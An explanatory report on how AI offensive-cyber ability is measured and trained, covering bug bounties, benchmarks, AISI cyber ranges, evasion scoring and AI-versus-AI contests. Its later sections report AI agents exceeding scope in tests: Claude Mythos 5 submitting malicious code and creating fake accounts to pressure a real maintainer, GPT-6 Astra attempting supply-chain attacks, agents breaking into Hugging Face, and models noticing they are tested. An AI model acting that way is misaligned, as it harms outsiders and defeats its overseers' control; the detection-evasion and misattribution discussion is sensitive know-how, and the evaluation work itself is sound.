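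HackerOne ranks hunters by reputation, which depends on how many flaws they report and what share of the reports organisations accept, not on earnings. According to *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, XBOW had made less than $40,000 since opening its account in February 2024, well below what professional bounty hunters make. Many of its accepted reports went to programmes that don't necessarily pay for reports. XBOW could also scan thousands of web applications at once, and it built a scoring system to pick the most promising. XBOW's first place is good evidence that the AI could find large numbers of real flaws, but weak evidence that it could find the flaws that top human hunters find.

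### Turning old bounties into an automatic test

Verdicts from bounty programmes can be reused to build automatic checks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues took 40 flaws for which organisations had paid $10 to $30,485, rebuilt the vulnerable software, and wrote programs to check whether an agent could find, exploit or patch each flaw. Humans had already done the slow work of judging the flaws, but setting up each system or task still took up to tens of hours.

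Many of these flaws don't cause a crash. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, any user could delete another organisation's project because the code didn't check who owned the project. To test whether an agent can find such a flaw, the grader runs the agent's attack on the vulnerable version and on repaired ones. CyberGym also compares vulnerable and repaired versions, but it looks for a crash. An agent that finds a flaw nobody has added to the benchmark usually gets no credit.

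The four agents with the best overall results scored as follows when given up to three attempts per task. The dollar figures are the bounties for the flaws they found or patched.

| Agent | Find | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90% ($14,152) |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90% ($14,422) |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
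| The researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60% ($11,285) |

Three of these agents found two flaws each, but their total bounties ranged from $1,025 to $2,400. A success rate alone doesn't show such differences. The two Codex agents patched 36 of the 40 flaws, yet each earned less than half the value of the largest single bounty. The researchers didn't assign a dollar value to exploits, because bounties pay for reporting and fixing flaws, and the harm from an attack is harder to value.

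Finding flaws was by far the hardest task. Telling the eight agents what type of flaw to look for raised the total value of their finds from $9,700 to $18,705, counting each flaw once for every agent that found it. Memorization probably explains little of the result, since $7,920 of the original $9,700 came from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

These scores are from 2025 models and are badly out of date as a measure of current ability. In November 2026, the leading model scored 80% on Vals AI's *CyberBench*, a different test of finding and patching flaws.

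### curl's maintainers and the flood of reports

curl's bug bounty, which began in April 2019, paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In most years the maintainers confirmed over 15% of the reports, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. In posts collected with *The pressure*, Stenberg blames AI-written reports of invented flaws, along with worse reports from people. LWN reports that he tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and tried public shaming, which worked only partly. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

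At that point, other open-source bounty programmes, including those of Ruby and Rails, had not seen a rise in reports comparable to curl's.

The reports curl received then improved quickly. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of an April post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports confirmed back at 15–16%, with nearly every report showing signs of AI help. Stenberg had suspected that money was attracting the bad reports. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI tools were improving at the same time, and the two effects can't be separated using curl's figures.

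Better reports meant more work for the maintainers. By May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them. For example, if each report takes three hours to assess, 15 reports in a month take 45 hours, and if 5% are real, the maintainers have about one vulnerability to fix. If 30 reports arrive and 15% are real, assessment takes 90 hours and the maintainers have four or five vulnerabilities to fix and announce.

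Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the flaws they were preparing to fix that October, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Since October 26 they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. This gives attackers a little more time to use those flaws.

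Google was still paying for reports on its open-source software, and its problem in October looked more like curl's in 2025. After a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It had warned in March about reports of invented bugs.

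### A real bug that isn't a vulnerability

Invented bugs are only part of the judges' work. In November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, an automated service that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities with programs to reproduce them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
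- One was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Many of the reports described unlikely combinations of settings that no user had ever encountered. An earlier scan with Mythos Preview had similar results. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says the security team spent hours reviewing five vulnerabilities that the AI called confirmed, and agreed that one was real. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

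Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends partly on who is judging and when. Because they receive so many reports, curl's maintainers have begun to require more before they call something a low-severity vulnerability. Anyone who trained a model with their verdicts as rewards would be using a standard that changes from month to month.

The crash check would not have covered most of these decisions. By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg estimates that using a language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of them. Years of fuzzing have probably removed many of curl's memory errors, so such errors may make up a larger share of the vulnerabilities in other projects.

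### Reviewing Mythos Preview's findings

Anthropic pays outside security firms to check flaws that its models find in open-source software. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that these figures don't show how often the model flags sound code.

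The larger review published in May partly answered this. It found that about 91% of the flaws were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for flaws of every severity as of May 22, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives them as of November 2. The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

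| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed about 27 flaws a day between those dates, but the unreviewed backlog still grew from about 21,000 to 32,000. At that pace they would need about three years to clear it, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without outside review, which moved the checking to people who were already short of time. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of everything reported, and some had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

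The 94% is also based on a looser standard than curl's, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. The rate may not hold for the remaining findings, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones.

### Making the finder prove it

When AI can produce findings this easily, human confirmation becomes the bottleneck. One way to reduce the load on the people who check reports is to charge for submitting them. People have suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report, but Stenberg thinks that international payments and refunds would create more work, and that a fee would put off some people with real findings.

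Asking for an executable proof has a similar effect without the payments. The finder has to make the attack work before anyone else spends time on it, and the maintainer can run the proof instead of reading hundreds of lines of text to work out whether the flaw exists. Stenberg says that writing such a proof used to be really complicated for reporters and now takes a prompt or two. An honest finder with a good model can therefore supply one with little effort, but someone reporting an invented flaw cannot.

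Supplying proof of a bug shifts only part of the work from maintainers to the reporter. OSS-Scanner's reports included programs to reproduce the problems, but curl's maintainers still needed days to decide which ones mattered. They also had to write many of the fixes themselves, because the AI's suggested patches were only sometimes close to what the code needed.

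## Cyber ranges and the scoring of multi-stage attacks

Researchers use cyber ranges to test what an AI agent could do once it is inside a network, which bug bounties barely measure. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can carry out a whole attack. The final check can be as simple as in a capture-the-flag exercise, because a program only has to confirm that the agent obtained a particular file or password. But the check gives only one result for dozens of steps, and getting that result can take more than a day.

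### Building and scoring a range

The designers of a range first choose its machines and how they connect. A simulated company might have a public web server, some office computers and a database that only a few of those computers can reach. The designers then create user accounts, decide what each account may do, and decide whether to plant weaknesses, such as a reused password or a program with a known flaw.

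SpecterOps, a US security company that helped the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) build its ranges, advertises simulated networks with "known completion paths" in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A known path guarantees that a solution exists, and designers can divide it into steps to give partial credit. Without one, a failed run is as hard to interpret as a failure on ExploitGym, because success may have been impossible.

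Some ranges start the agent outside the company's network, while others give it a foothold inside. Every run on a range needs the same starting point, so the operators have to restore every machine after each run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by using what a different model had already done to the target. A score from such a run partly measures the earlier model's work.

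AISI's range The Last Ones is an example of step-by-step scoring. The agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a small company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The route has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The agent explores the network, steals passwords, moves between machines and works out what unfamiliar programs do. It can use up to 100 million tokens, far more text than a model can work with at once, so the agent's software condenses earlier work during the run.

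### Why long attacks fail

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent gets one try at each, and a single failure ends the run. If each step independently works 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 72% of the time.

Agents on a range can usually try a failed step again, which changes the result a great deal. If each try works with probability p and the agent gets k independent tries at every step, the chance of completing all 32 steps is (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)³²:

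| Success rate per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

An agent that fails 20% of its attempts but gets three attempts at each step does slightly better than one that fails 1% of its attempts and can't retry. Noticing and recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them.

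Retries help much less if the failures have a common cause. If the 5% is made up of steps the model doesn't know how to do, the attack still works only 19% of the time, however often the model tries. An agent may also fail to notice a mistake. If it misreads which account a password belongs to, it could waste hours on plans that depend on the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as TechInformed describes it, concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Results from later in 2026 have made that conclusion outdated, but ranges can still expose these kinds of failure, which single exercises mostly can't.

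Alternative routes help too, especially if the agent can switch partway. With two separate 32-step routes and a 95% success rate per step, the chance that at least one works is about 35%. If the attack instead has four stages of eight steps, with two independent routes through each stage, the chance rises to about 62%, because a failed step closes only one route through one stage. An intruder on a live network can't use retries and detours as freely, since failures may alert the defenders.

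### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A check on the final data alone would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

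AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. In the simple model with one try per step, the completion rate doubles from 30% to 60% when the success rate per step rises from about 96.3% to 98.4%, so a modest gain in reliability can produce a large gain on a range. The difference between the two models could also be luck, since two equally good models could easily differ by three successes in ten runs.

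The results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, make luck a less likely explanation. The range includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier Mythos Preview never completed it, while the newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. The earlier model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

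GPT-5.5's results also show how much harder a complete attack can be than a single task. AISI estimated that six of its single tasks would each take experts more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time without that limit. But it failed seven of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. That range takes experts longer than any of the six tasks, which probably explains part of the difference.

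Both ranges were easy targets because they were small, undefended networks and the agent started with access. But AISI's scores may understate what the models could do with more compute. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, argues that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

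### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing and building a much harder range, Zero Energy. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separately managed corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic, and attack-detection software on its machines.

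The designers did not plant an attack route in the network. The agent started on an attacker's machine that could connect to the network, but it had no account for the company's Windows systems. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's main administrator account. An intruder should need administrative control to get this hash, so it works as a flag without the designers having to add one.

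AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models named in the title solved the range in every completed run:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

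GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it might not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in 20. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, is still far too large to be due to chance.

AISI's caveats affect what the result means for real networks:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Evaluators do this to limit refusals and measure the most a model can do, as CAISI explains of its own tests. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do.
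- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the agent reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards. This amounted to an internal foothold that AISI had not intended, so the runs are weak evidence about the first stage of an intrusion.
- AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
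- The network was small and did not use cloud services to manage its accounts, as most organisations now do.

Some of the differences may have made Zero Energy harder than a real network. It had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which can give an intruder an easy way in. AISI also says better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

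Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI says a model can qualify for this rating if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is a fairly direct test of that ability, except that the foothold was accidental and no one fought back.

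### Real products in a controlled test

A range built for testing can differ from real systems in ways its designers overlooked. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that instead uses real software and devices, including phones, routers, databases and browsers. Irregular sets the starting position and the objective, such as reading a protected file on a phone, and uses a hidden value as the flag. It does not tell the agent which flaw to use or where to look.

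Milestones are harder to define when nobody knows the route to a solution. Irregular therefore plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got information from outside the browser. Experts judge unclear cases of partial progress, but a full solution needs objective proof.

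In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rates by predicted difficulty were:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are rough at best. Difficulty is hard to predict when nobody knows whether a flaw exists, and some of the Elite challenges may have no solution.

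GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One let it run commands on a server through a widely used database system. Another let it run code in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, so an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary browser. The hidden value correctly confirmed that the model had met Irregular's objective, but that objective was easier than a real attacker's would be.

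Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model could always defeat its hardened network. These findings are compatible if Irregular and AISI mean different things by "hardened". An intruder on a company network can look for the weakest of many services, whereas a FrontierCyber challenge may allow only one way in, such as a text message to an up-to-date phone. Zero Energy also had some protections turned off.

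Irregular uses another benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, to test the coordination of whole attacks. According to Irregular, the benchmark's designers study real incidents and draw attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes and what each step requires. They then build new environments with similar choices. Some include simulated employees who vary in gullibility, or meeting recordings in which somebody mentions a password.

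GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate on these scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% on Irregular's separate network attack tasks, so most of its failures here probably came from difficulty combining skills it already had. Some steps in the scenarios may also be harder than those tasks. Irregular acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce the human behaviour and defences of a real organisation.

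### The cost of practising on ranges

The results above come from tests, and training on ranges would be much slower and more expensive than training on single exercises. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, more than the $121 that Normann and colleagues spent on training their small model to gain administrator rights. A group of eight such runs would cost about $1,300. If a training step used roughly 1,000 hacking attempts, as Xiaomi's did, each step would cost about $168,000 at the same price per run. An AI company would pay less to run its own model, but it would also need 1,000 copies of the network to run the attempts at once.

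Slow results are also a problem for trainers. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took longer than 42.6 hours, and a trainer who needs a whole group of runs to finish has to wait for the slowest. With physical phones or routers, the number of parallel attempts also depends on how many devices the trainers own. Irregular keeps racks of these devices and has to reset each one.

A model also learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when all its attempts get the same verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range and one of its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra, always did, so neither could have learned from such a reward there. AISI spent five months on that range, while the automated method in CTF-Dojo sets up an exercise in half a second.

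Trainers could save the network's state at each milestone and let the model practise one stage at a time, which would give faster feedback and more chances of partial success. But a model that always starts from a clean saved state gets less practice at recovering from its own earlier mistakes, and that practice is one of the main reasons to use a range.

### Planning that nobody scores

A range can reward good planning in a long attack without anyone judging the plan, even though planning seems hard to grade. If better plans reach the final goal more often, training on whether the attack reaches that goal makes the choices behind those plans more likely.

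Suppose that in half of its attempts, a model keeps careful notes on the passwords it finds. It succeeds in 40% of the attempts with notes and 10% of those without, or 25% overall. Under GRPO, attempts with notes have an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +0.35, and attempts without notes have about −0.35. Training therefore makes the model more likely to take notes, even though the check never reads them.

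The agents on Zero Energy did things that would be hard to grade directly. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. AISI asked only for the password hash, so it could detect the effects of this work with a simple check. But AISI did not train the models, so its results don't show whether the models learned to plan from outcomes like this or from practice on other tasks, such as programming.

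Outcomes are a weak training signal for decisions that have only a small effect. If a choice raised the chance of success from 25% to 26%, a trainer would need about 15,000 attempts with each option before the difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for separating an effect from chance. At $168 per attempt, the comparison would cost about $5 million. A model can therefore learn to avoid serious planning mistakes from outcome checks much more easily than it can learn fine judgement.

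They also reward only the planning that matters on the range. If no one is defending the network, the agent gains nothing from patience, and a bonus for speed would discourage it. Results on Irregular's separate evasion tasks suggest that stealth can lag behind other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, despite its large gains elsewhere.

### What the outcome leaves out

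A stolen password hash is the same whether the agent worked quietly or crashed half the company's machines. Designers can check for some of these differences by adding conditions to the task. Irregular says, for example, that future FrontierCyber challenges could require an agent to reach its objective without setting off particular alerts. But designers have to think of each condition in advance, and a model may do something they didn't consider.

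AISI encountered this problem in July 2026, when one of its cyber tests affected people outside the institute. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment.

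AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved this way. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm explains little of the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

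Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra, like Claude, exceeded its permitted scope. This happened in independent tests, although OpenAI had praised the model for "respecting task boundaries".

If a check covers only the final result, the agent is not penalised for deceiving an outsider, and training would reinforce the deception whenever it helped. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders during a test, but it does not teach the model to leave them alone. Trainers could instead simulate bystanders and fail any run in which the agent attacks one. A program can enforce that rule when the forbidden act is connecting to a particular machine, but it is much harder to write one that detects when a polite message to a maintainer is part of a fraud.

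## Staying undetected and responding to live defenders

An intruder can have every technical skill an attack needs and still fail because somebody notices and shuts them out. Security specialists call an attacker's efforts to stay unnoticed and hard to trace operational security. It includes several skills, and a program can check some of them much better than others:

- Avoiding automatic alerts is partly checkable, because trainers can count the alerts on a practice network.
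- Reacting to a defender who changes passwords or cuts off machines is checkable only if the practice network has a realistic opponent.
- Avoiding later identification is barely checkable, because investigators may take months and may use evidence from outside the network.

### What silence proves

Many organisations use endpoint detection, software on their computers that monitors for attack behaviour and raises alerts or blocks it. An alert on a practice network is clear evidence that the agent did something visible, but the absence of an alert is much weaker evidence that it went unnoticed, since the defenders may be watching quietly or may read the logs weeks later. Detection products are also closed, so trainers usually can't inspect their rules. Their makers keep changing the products, so behaviour that raises no alert one month could raise one the next.

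Defenders can also plant decoys, such as a fake server or a password that no employee would use. A password that works is normally a reliable sign of progress, but if it's a decoy, using it alerts the defenders to the break-in.

Counting alerts can also make an agent seem easier to catch than it is, because an alert does little harm to an intruder if nobody acts on it. Busy monitoring systems produce far more alerts than people can read.

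Trainers also can't reward an agent only for setting off no alerts, because an agent that does nothing would earn the reward. Irregular's evasion tasks therefore require the agent to complete a task while avoiding monitoring software.

### How small risks add up

If each action carries a 2% risk of notice and the risks are independent, the chance that 50 actions all go unnoticed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Longer attacks need a much lower risk per action:

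| Risk of notice per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent can make up for mistakes by trying again on an undefended range, but on a defended network each new try adds risk. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each try works 80% of the time, and each try has a 2% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the attack. With unlimited tries, the agent finishes about 45% of the time. Raising the success rate of each try to 99% increases that to only about 52%. If tries carried no risk of alerting the defenders, the agent would always finish at either success rate.

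In practice, the risks of detection from different actions aren't independent. Detection software may catch one kind of action nearly every time and miss another entirely. An agent that learns which actions are safe can reduce its risk sharply, but a different product may have different rules, so the same actions may not be safe there.

Showing that an agent reliably avoids detection is also expensive. If defenders noticed 1% of its attacks, it would still complete 300 practice runs in a row undetected about 5% of the time. Trainers would therefore need about 300 consecutive undetected runs to be reasonably confident that the detection rate was below 1%. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $50,000 for one version of one defence.

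### Irregular's evasion tasks

The clearest comparison between stealth and other hacking skills comes from Irregular's "Atomic" tasks, which are short and each test a single skill. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that experts write them privately and avoid overlap with public exercises, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The average success rates of two OpenAI models were:

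| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

There were only 22 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. If all tasks have equal weight, it could average 52% on evasion with two complete failures only if there were at least five evasion tasks. It would have averaged about 87% on the other three if there were five, or 65% on the other eight if there were ten.

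With so few tasks, each one strongly affects the average. If there were five, a model that went from never solving one to always solving it would gain 20 points. The one-point rise could therefore be the net result of a large improvement on one task and a decline on another.

GPT-6 Astra may have improved at exploitation by more than the 15 points shown, because it reached the maximum score. Its evasion score had plenty of room to rise, so a ceiling can't explain why it stayed flat. The gap between 100% and 52% is harder to interpret, because it depends on how difficult Irregular made each set of tasks. The model had not mastered exploitation despite scoring 100%, since it failed most of the harder challenges on real products in FrontierCyber.

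These results fit the view that AI improves faster where checks are better, but they don't establish it. Irregular could score its evasion tasks, so a developer could presumably build similar ones for training. OpenAI may have done little such training, perhaps because programmers and defenders have less use for a model that can evade detection.

### Two intrusions that somebody noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, Ross McKerchar of Sophos, which sells detection software, calls the attack loud and says that existing detections caught it. The agents exploited flaws, stole passwords and other credentials, and used them to move between systems, much as human intruders do. But they still got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new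 skill* (2026).

McKerchar says stealth is difficult for AI because models have no public collection of stealth methods to learn from and because "nothing in a coding-derived reward loop rewards not getting caught". The second reason is similar to the argument about automatic checks. But developers could add a reward for avoiding detection, so that reason describes how they train models now rather than a permanent limit.

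The Hugging Face case is weak evidence about how well an agent could avoid detection if it tried. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test, and there is no sign that anyone had asked them to stay hidden.

AISI also noticed its own July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against outsiders during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team spotted unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Both incidents became public because somebody noticed them. An AI agent that stayed hidden would not be among the known cases, so those cases probably make AI attacks look easier to detect than they are on average.

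### Twenty contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

AISI's ranges have had no defenders who respond to an attack, so evidence about live defenders comes from elsewhere. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 contests on two simulated networks, always with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

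One network represented a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise, represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines divided into more strictly separated parts. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker started, and each contest lasted about six hours in total.

The researchers told the attacker to imitate one of five hacking groups that analysts have linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled in each contest:

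| Group imitated | Company, Opus 4.6 defending | Company, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten contests on the company network as compromises and none of the ten on the military network. They classify the two contests with two captured machines differently. They count the one on the company network as a compromise, although it falls short of their threshold of three machines or control of the central system that manages accounts. They count the one on the military network as a successful defence because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

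Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided the outcome. The layout clearly mattered, because the company network let an intruder move around easily, while the military one confined the attacker to its outer parts. But the two networks also differed in difficulty. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. The attackers in the contests had only five and a half hours, so they might have failed on the military network even without a defender. However, Balassone and colleagues report that these attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans, so extra time alone might not have helped.

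The defender also affected how many machines the attacker took over. On the company network, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini.

### Stealth did not decide the contests

Defenders usually noticed the attacker, but this often didn't prevent losses. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and that defender still lost all 12 machines counted in the contest. In another contest, the attacker took over the whole company network in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. On the military network, some defenders took up to 90 minutes to notice the attacker and still lost nothing.

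Preparation mattered more. Some of the company's security tools still had their default passwords, and the attacker used those tools against the defender when it failed to change them. The attacker got much less far when the defender did change the passwords. The contests are therefore a limited test of how an attacker reacts to a live opponent, because the most important defensive move often came before the attack began.

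The attacker showed some signs of adapting. In one contest, the defender closed off the server that managed the company's accounts, and the attacker reached it through another machine it already controlled. In another, the attacker deleted the defender's firewall rules, which decide what traffic a machine accepts.

The attackers did little to avoid detection. They mostly gave themselves away by scanning the network and guessing passwords, in one case more than 80,000 times. None disguised its traffic or removed its traces, even though some of the groups they were imitating are known for such care. Naming a stealthy group and describing its methods was evidently not enough to make the model stealthy. Balassone and colleagues have not yet tested instructions that focus on stealth, and Opus 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

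In eight of the ten company contests, the attackers became harder to detect when they took over the defender's own management software, because their commands looked like ordinary administration. They may have chosen this route for convenience rather than stealth. In one of these contests, the attacker also got into the monitoring system and searched its 48,000 alerts for usernames. An intruder with that access could see which of its actions had raised alerts.

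### Defenders that win by switching everything off

A fairer way to measure the effect of a defender is to run the same attack on the same network with and without one. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, did this in one-hour sessions on two other networks, with Opus 4.6 attacking. The number of flags captured was:

| Defence by Opus 4.6 | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
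|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The attacker could usually go around a single defended machine, so defending only one achieved little. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely, and a single agent with access to the whole network could do this for less than $3.

But on the larger network, the defenders won by blocking connections so broadly that nobody could reach any server. A company that did this would have to stop working. The score counted only flags, so making the network unusable counted as a perfect defence. The availability score in DARPA's 2016 contest guarded against this.

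An attacker would learn nothing from practising against defenders like these, because every attempt would fail. Useful training needs a defender that the attacker can sometimes beat, on a network that still has to serve its users.

### Identifying the attacker afterwards

After an intrusion, investigators often compare the attacker's methods with those of known groups. Balassone and colleagues argue that AI agents will make this comparison much less reliable. All 20 attacks began in the same way, whichever group the model was imitating. Later in the company contests, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the model used to imitate each group also appeared in that group's official profile. An attacker could therefore point investigators towards another group by asking a model to imitate it.

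The percentages don't show that an investigator would be fooled. No investigator took part in the study, and real ones may have other evidence, such as payments or the ownership of rented servers. Malware written by the attacker can also be a valuable clue, but the agents wrote none. The profiles of different groups also overlap, so one attack could fit several of them.

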